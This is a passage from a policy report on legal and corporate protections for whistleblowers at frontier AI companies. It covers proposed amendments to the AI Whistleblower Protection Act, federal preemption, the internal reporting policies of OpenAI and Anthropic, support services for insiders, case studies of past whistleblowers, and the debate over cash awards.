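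Finally, if an employer punished someone within 90 days of a protected report, courts would presume that the report was the reason unless the employer showed otherwise. California already has such a rule. The presumption would help people whose only evidence is timing. It would also add to a worry the newsletter Out of Control raised about SB 53, that employees who expect to be laid off will file weak reports to protect themselves. Employers would have to carefully document their reasons for any dismissal in that period. Gitau and colleagues would also let a court protect a worker's job while her case continues, as SB 53 does.

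### Banning contracts that silence people

The AIWPA would stop a company from using an NDA to defeat a whistleblower's claim, but the company could still ask her to sign one. Gitau and colleagues think this protection comes too late, because many people who have signed a broad NDA will never report anything.

Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. They say the GAO found that sweeping NDAs discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know this. The GAO was studying how selected federal agencies handle reports of wrongdoing, so this is indirect evidence about AI companies, but the same reasoning probably applies to them.

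The amendments would copy SEC Rule 21F-17, which makes it illegal to impede someone from reporting to the SEC. The SEC can punish a company for a contract that restricts such reports, even if the contract has not stopped anyone from making one. It brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, including one that led to an $18 million penalty. The amendments would bar an AI company from imposing, keeping or threatening to enforce an agreement that a worker could reasonably understand to forbid protected reports.

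LawAI's guide considered a direct ban of this kind but suggested that making the agreements unenforceable might be less controversial. The GAO finding strengthens the case for a ban, because a worker who doesn't know her rights gains little from a clause that would help her in court. Even a ban would not have let Daniel Kokotajlo criticise OpenAI publicly without risking his equity, because a company could still forbid public criticism if the contract clearly allowed reports to officials and managers.

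### Should the law protect going public?

Bullock and Arnold accept that the AIWPA protects only reports made to officials or within the company, since a broader law could expose trade secrets. LawAI's guide adds that publishing the details of a dangerous capability could help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

AIWI's own position is less settled. In the best-practice guide, Ganz and Koch note that international standards protect public disclosure in cases of grave danger or persistent inaction, but they advise against including it in American law because it would be unprecedented. Yet in the same month they joined Gitau and Sayidali in proposing exactly that for the AIWPA, as a last resort. Their amendment would protect a worker who goes public if one of these conditions applies:

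- she has already reported through internal or official channels, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time;
- she reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health;
- she reasonably believes that reporting through those channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

Gitau and colleagues still call this unprecedented in the United States, but they argue that the law should reflect AI developers' own description of their technology as unprecedented and high-risk. They also present the proposal as an alternative to heavier regulation, since companies could move quickly if insiders were free to alert the public when something went wrong.

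The case for allowing whistleblowers to go to the press as a last resort is strongest when officials have been warned and done nothing. The condition about retaliation is much looser, because fear of retaliation is the reason whistleblower laws exist, and a large share of potential whistleblowers could reasonably claim it and go straight to the press. The proposal excludes classified information but not trade secrets, which leaves LawAI's main objection unanswered. A narrower version could protect someone who publicly describes a danger but not someone who publishes model weights or instructions for exploiting the model.

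### The Great American AI Act and preemption

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft is 269 pages long, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). It would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and undergo independent audits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that in exchange it would block, or preempt, some state AI laws for three years.

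The draft's whistleblower section protects only people who report violations of federal law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the lack of effective protection "a serious defect" and treats the AIWPA as the gold standard. He thinks the section adds little because state laws, including California's, already protect reports of federal violations. The section's narrow scope is odd because Obernolte also introduced the AIWPA in the House. He then called protecting people who report AI security vulnerabilities "a matter of national security", in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Trahan's office has signalled that it may be willing to fix the section.

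Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but he thinks it would do more harm than good as written because its preemption is too broad. It would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, which he expects to include SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois.

If SB 53 no longer applied, whistleblowers might lose its protection for reporting catastrophic danger, which the draft does not replace. They would also lose the protection § 1102.5 now gives them for reporting breaches of SB 53's duties. The draft's own transparency rules would make up for part of this, because § 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law.

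A coalition of ten organisations and seven individuals had rejected such a bargain six months before the draft appeared. They supported the AIWPA in a letter of 2 December 2025, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), but said that Congress must never trade it for preemption. The signatories included the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project, Psst.org, Kokotajlo, Lessig and Stuart Russell. They argued that a right to report violations is of little use if Congress has removed the laws that a company might violate.

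That argument is strongest against preemption with no federal rules to replace the state ones, as the coalition expected at the time. It is weaker against the draft, which would create substantial federal duties. But the coalition also warned that preemption would remove protection for reporting catastrophic risks that break no law, and the draft's whistleblower section would not restore it. Adding the AIWPA's standard would resolve this objection, but not the coalition's wider opposition to overriding state laws.

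### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The AIWPA has been with the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions since May 2025, and wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a tracker page from June 2026, lists no later action. Senator Chuck Grassley's office says 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in June 2025 to support the bill. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he can't move the bill forward himself.

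In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons filed nearly identical protections as Senate amendment 6115 to the fiscal 2027 defence bill, which Congress treats as legislation it must pass every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, although the AIWPA's text already covers independent contractors.

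There is no public sign that the Senate has adopted amendment 6115. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists dozens of amendments to the same bill that were "ordered to lie on the table", meaning that senators had not yet considered them but could take them up later. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee.

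The Great American AI Act was still a draft in August. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a separate bill that would make AI companies show they were taking reasonable precautions against harm (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). If Congress imposed such a duty, § 1102.5 would protect California employees who reported a breach.

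No AI company seems to have publicly opposed the AIWPA. Bullock and Arnold found no substantial industry pushback in mid-2025 and noted that Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, usually a critic of AI regulation, had reacted favourably to SB 53's whistleblower provisions. This is weak evidence that companies would accept the AIWPA, because they have had little reason to fight a bill still in committee. In California, legislators removed contractors from SB 53 only days before the final votes, citing opposition concerns. If the AIWPA does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

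## What can company policies and outside support do, and what makes insiders speak up?

Companies could adopt many of these protections without waiting for Congress. On 30 July 2025 AIWI launched "Publish Your Policies", a campaign asking frontier AI companies to start by publishing their internal whistleblowing policies. These policies explain who can report a concern, who will look into it and how the company will protect the person who raised it. More than 30 organisations and experts backed the campaign at its launch, including Stuart Russell, Lawrence Lessig, Transparency International and the National Whistleblower Center, according to AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025).

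### Which companies have published a policy?

AIWI's campaign page *AI Companies* rates each company's openness on three levels. A company at Level 0 discloses little more than that a policy exists. At Level 1, it publishes the full policy, including how it investigates reports and how long this takes. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and how many whistleblowers later left. AIWI found that OpenAI had reached Level 1 and that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral were at Level 0.

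The rating measures only openness, so a company could score well with a bad policy. AIWI argues that publication still helps, because outsiders can then criticise the policy and employees can compare employers. It also points out that these policies contain no trade secrets, and that companies such as ASML and Heineken already publish theirs. Karl Koch told Transformer, in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, that one AI company, which he would not name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

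Anthropic became the second company to publish its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. How much the campaign contributed is hard to tell, because Anthropic had already said it expected to share more soon in a survey response included in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). As of 3 June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still the only two of nine leading companies with a public policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), though a third may have published since. Meta and Google DeepMind had shared some details in a survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline.

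Google DeepMind, Mistral and xAI have all signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes that the code gives publishing a whistleblower policy as an example of a healthy risk culture. Because publishing is only an example, the three companies have not broken the code by keeping their policies private.

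### How do the OpenAI and Anthropic policies compare?

OpenAI first published a three-page policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit contracts, and replaced it with a 13-page version in January 2026. The table compares OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) with Anthropic's policy, as described in AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
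|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for managing the risks of its models |
| Who receives safety reports | The Compliance team, which can take them to senior leaders or a board committee | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the company's president if the report is about that officer |
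| Anonymity | A hotline through which staff can report and answer questions anonymously | Anonymous reports through a tool called NAVEX |
| Protection | No retaliation for good-faith reports to the company or to outside authorities | Anthropic describes internal reports of breaches as legally protected from retaliation |
| Independence from the legal team | Unclear, although Compliance now runs the process | Reports go first to the officer, not to the lawyers |

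OpenAI's policy is much broader and tells staff that they can go to a regulator or Congress without warning the company first. AIWI objected to the legal team's central role in the old version because a company's lawyers have a duty to protect the company, not the whistleblower. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations.

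AIWI also praised OpenAI's new deadlines, perhaps too generously. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but it lists these deadlines only for reports of misconduct. When someone raises an AI safety concern, OpenAI promises that Compliance will tell them when its review has ended, and notes that this review is not a formal investigation. An employee who reports a colleague for deliberately breaking a safety rule therefore gets deadlines, but one who reports that the rule leaves a dangerous gap may not.

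Anthropic's policy is weak in a different way because it covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic can rewrite. Once the company drops a commitment, nobody can report a breach of it through this channel. Bullock and Arnold make a similar objection to the California working group's draft. The Future of Life Institute criticises Anthropic for weakening its commitment to pause development in the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says other policies cover other kinds of misconduct, but it had not published them by December 2025.

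In their July 2026 guide, Ganz and Koch recommend that a company's internal channel should:

- be anonymous and confidential;
- be independent of executives and the legal team, ideally with the board in charge;
- give the whistleblower monthly updates;
- share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter;
- ideally, let staff report directly to the board.

Anthropic and OpenAI both let employees report anonymously, but neither clearly has independent people handle the reports. Anthropic sends them to its own senior officers. At OpenAI, Compliance decides whether a safety concern reaches the board's Safety and Security Committee, and AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is. OpenAI does not promise monthly updates or quarterly reports in its policy, although SB 53 requires both for covered employees. It may provide them anyway, but employees could not tell from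 the policy. Anthropic does better on monitoring because it has committed to internal and external reviews of whether people comply with its policy. AIWI says that publishing usage and outcomes would make Anthropic the first AI company at Level 2.

### How much protection does a policy give?

A company's promise not to retaliate is weaker than a law. AIWI explains that internal policies usually create no enforceable rights, and most American technology workers are employed "at will", so their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. Reporting only inside the company can also leave an employee without some legal protections. The Supreme Court has held that the Dodd-Frank Act, the finance law behind the SEC's whistleblower awards, protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. In California, § 1102.5 does protect internal reports of lawbreaking.

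The National Whistleblower Center advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels. AIWI cites research by Kohn and others in which internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't show that internal reporting is more dangerous, because if most whistleblowers start inside the company, most victims of retaliation will have done so too. According to figures from 2021, three-quarters of the people who received SEC awards had first raised their concerns internally. AIWI gives more moderate advice than the Center, recommending that insiders see an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern anywhere.

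The latest safety index also suggests that good policies don't guarantee good treatment. A panel of seven experts graded each company's governance and accountability using four indicators, three of which concerned whistleblowing. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The other four, including xAI and Mistral, failed. Even the highest-graded companies scored at or near zero on standards for investigations and on checking that their whistleblowing systems work. Reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable but marked the company down for attempts to suppress dissent, including enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The index is not fully independent of AIWI's campaign, since AIWI's listed backers include the Future of Life Institute and Russell, who sat on the panel.

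In early November 2026, Google DeepMind researchers were petitioning their managers to free them from a contract term that forbids them to criticise the company, even after they leave. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which relies on a Washington Post report, calls this an NDA, but it works as a non-disparagement agreement. Google told the Post that it did not plan to enforce the term against former staff. The company had begun removing the term from new contracts but had not changed the old ones. One employee said, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people".

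That employee is probably right about the effect, given what the GAO reportedly found about unenforceable NDAs, but may not be right about Google's motive. Publishing a whistleblowing policy would not solve this problem, because the researchers want to speak publicly. Google could solve much of it by releasing current and former staff in writing, though they would still have to protect confidential information.

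### Getting advice without revealing secrets

An employee who is worried by a test result may not know whether it is really dangerous. Asking an outside expert could break her NDA, and asking a colleague could expose her. AIWI's Third Opinion service tries to solve this in stages, which AIWI describes as follows:

1. The insider sends a question through a secure form, without giving her name or any sensitive information.
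2. She and AIWI choose independent experts who could answer it.
3. AIWI puts the question to the experts in confidence and sends her their answers through an anonymous, encrypted tool.
4. If the answers reassure her, she can stop. If they don't, AIWI helps her find an organisation that can give legally privileged advice, which means that the law generally keeps their conversations confidential.
5. Where the law allows, AIWI introduces the experts to that organisation, which may know whistleblower law well but have little knowledge of AI.

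The evaluator in Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack case, for example, could ask what test results would make a security researcher want to delay a release. She would not have to name the model or reveal her own results, but she would have to judge whether the expert's general answer applied to her model. A more detailed question would get a more useful answer, but it might identify her, especially if only a few people had seen the results. She should also be careful about what she tells AIWI, because it sends people elsewhere for privileged advice, which suggests its own conversations may not be privileged.

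AIWI's Contact Hub lists specialised nonprofits and lawyers, many of whom work for free. AIWI also helps whistleblowers find grants for their legal defence. Psst.org supports insiders too, and its director, Jennifer Gibson, contributed to AIWI's review of OpenAI's 2024 policy. AIWI says most insiders seek help far too late. By then they may have signed an exit agreement or raised their concern in a way the law does not protect.

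### What past cases show

The most systematic evidence on why people speak up comes from other industries. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew a random sample from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri spent up to three hours on each case, using interviews and news reports to record the whistleblowers' motives, what they did and what happened to them. The results appear as a range where information was missing.

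At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and 27% had a financial one. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and 43–57% suffered career damage. The main deterrents were fear of retaliation (43–83%), social pressure (47–77%) and doubt that anyone would act on the report (40–83%). Half made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83% had reported outside it by their last. Only four people sought anonymity, and two of them were later identified.

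The figure for moral motives may be too high, since whistleblowers have good reason to present themselves as selfless. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case, and they note that an earlier study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers also found that moral motives came first. A more serious problem is that their sample includes only famous people whose reports succeeded, so it cannot show how they differed from colleagues who stayed silent or whom nobody believed. The sample probably also understates how often people want anonymity, because anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous.

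The researchers recommend a central government office for AI whistleblowers that would accept anonymous reports, advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation, and pay cash awards. They also want the office to have enough staff. They say critics of the SEC's programme complain that 30–50 employees have to sift through tens of thousands of tips a year.

#### The AI cases

AIWI and Blueprint for Free Speech, a whistleblower support organisation, have collected 22 cases from AI and big technology companies, chosen from more than 70 using public sources. Six involve named people, including Daniel Kokotajlo, the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen and Timnit Gebru, who studied the ethics of AI at Google. According to AIWI, all six tried internal channels before going outside, and some change at the company followed each time. Three of the six founded organisations that work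 on AI accountability, while Lukasz Krupski, who raised safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remained unemployed.

It is harder to establish what these people changed. AIWI writes that Kokotajlo's case influenced SB 53 and the AIWPA, but later on the same page says the direct link to policy is unknown, which is the safer claim. AIWI also selected cases that had already attracted attention, so it is not surprising that all six had some effect.

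The other 16 cases involve insiders who spoke anonymously to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. In one, sources said that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days. In another, sources said that OpenAI's security team had used a custom version of ChatGPT, with access to staff messages and email, to identify who could have leaked information to the press. OpenAI promises anonymity on its hotline, but this does not protect someone who talks to a reporter, and its policy lists media leaks as misconduct.

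Neither SB 53 nor the AIWPA as introduced would protect any of these 16 disclosures to the press. This is a weaker argument for protecting people who go public than it seems, because AIWI found the cases through public sources, where a confidential report to a regulator or a manager would rarely appear. The database therefore can't show how often insiders choose the press over an official channel.

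#### Do insiders trust the government to act?

AIWI has also surveyed employees of frontier AI companies. No respondent was confident that the government would understand their concerns or act on them, according to AIWI's *Publications*. That summary does not give the number of respondents or explain how AIWI found them. If only a few people answered, or if AIWI mostly reached people who were already worried, the result would be weak evidence about lab employees in general.

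The finding fits other evidence. Many of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had the same doubt. In separate interviews, AIWI found that a large share of AI insiders did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One former insider said that managers were automatically notified when someone took training on it. Ganz and Koch say the main deterrent to whistleblowing is the belief that nothing will happen. They want agencies to have access to AI experts and to reply by fixed deadlines. The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months.

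Nobody seems to have measured whether an AI-specific whistleblower law makes people more likely to report. Even California's forthcoming annual figures on reports under SB 53 will be hard to interpret without knowing how many people reported before the law or how many stayed silent after it.

### Should whistleblowers get cash awards?

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects because of their information. In fiscal year 2024, it received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, according to Beri and Baker. They suggest a higher percentage for AI, because employees may be giving up very lucrative careers.

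Their own cases provide little direct evidence for this, since only four of the 30 people used a process that could have paid them. The argument rests more on the SEC's record and on other researchers' experiments, in which rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing.

One objection to awards is that they encourage false reports. Beri and Baker reply that false reports do little harm to compliance as long as officials rarely act on them, which is another reason to hire enough staff. Awards might also weaken people's moral motives, though the two say the experimental evidence on this is mixed. Companies could also use a very generous programme as a reason to resist audits and other rules.

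A bigger difficulty for AI is that an award is a share of a penalty. SB 53's maximum civil penalty is $1 million, so a 30% award would be at most $300,000, less than a typical engineer at Anthropic reports earning in a year. An employee who warns of a danger that breaks no law would get nothing, because there would be no penalty to share. Beri and Baker recognise that penalties must be large enough for awards to work. Ganz and Koch do not recommend awards in their guide. They would instead fine companies that retaliate and, ideally, give the money to the whistleblower, so she would be paid only if the company had retaliated against her.
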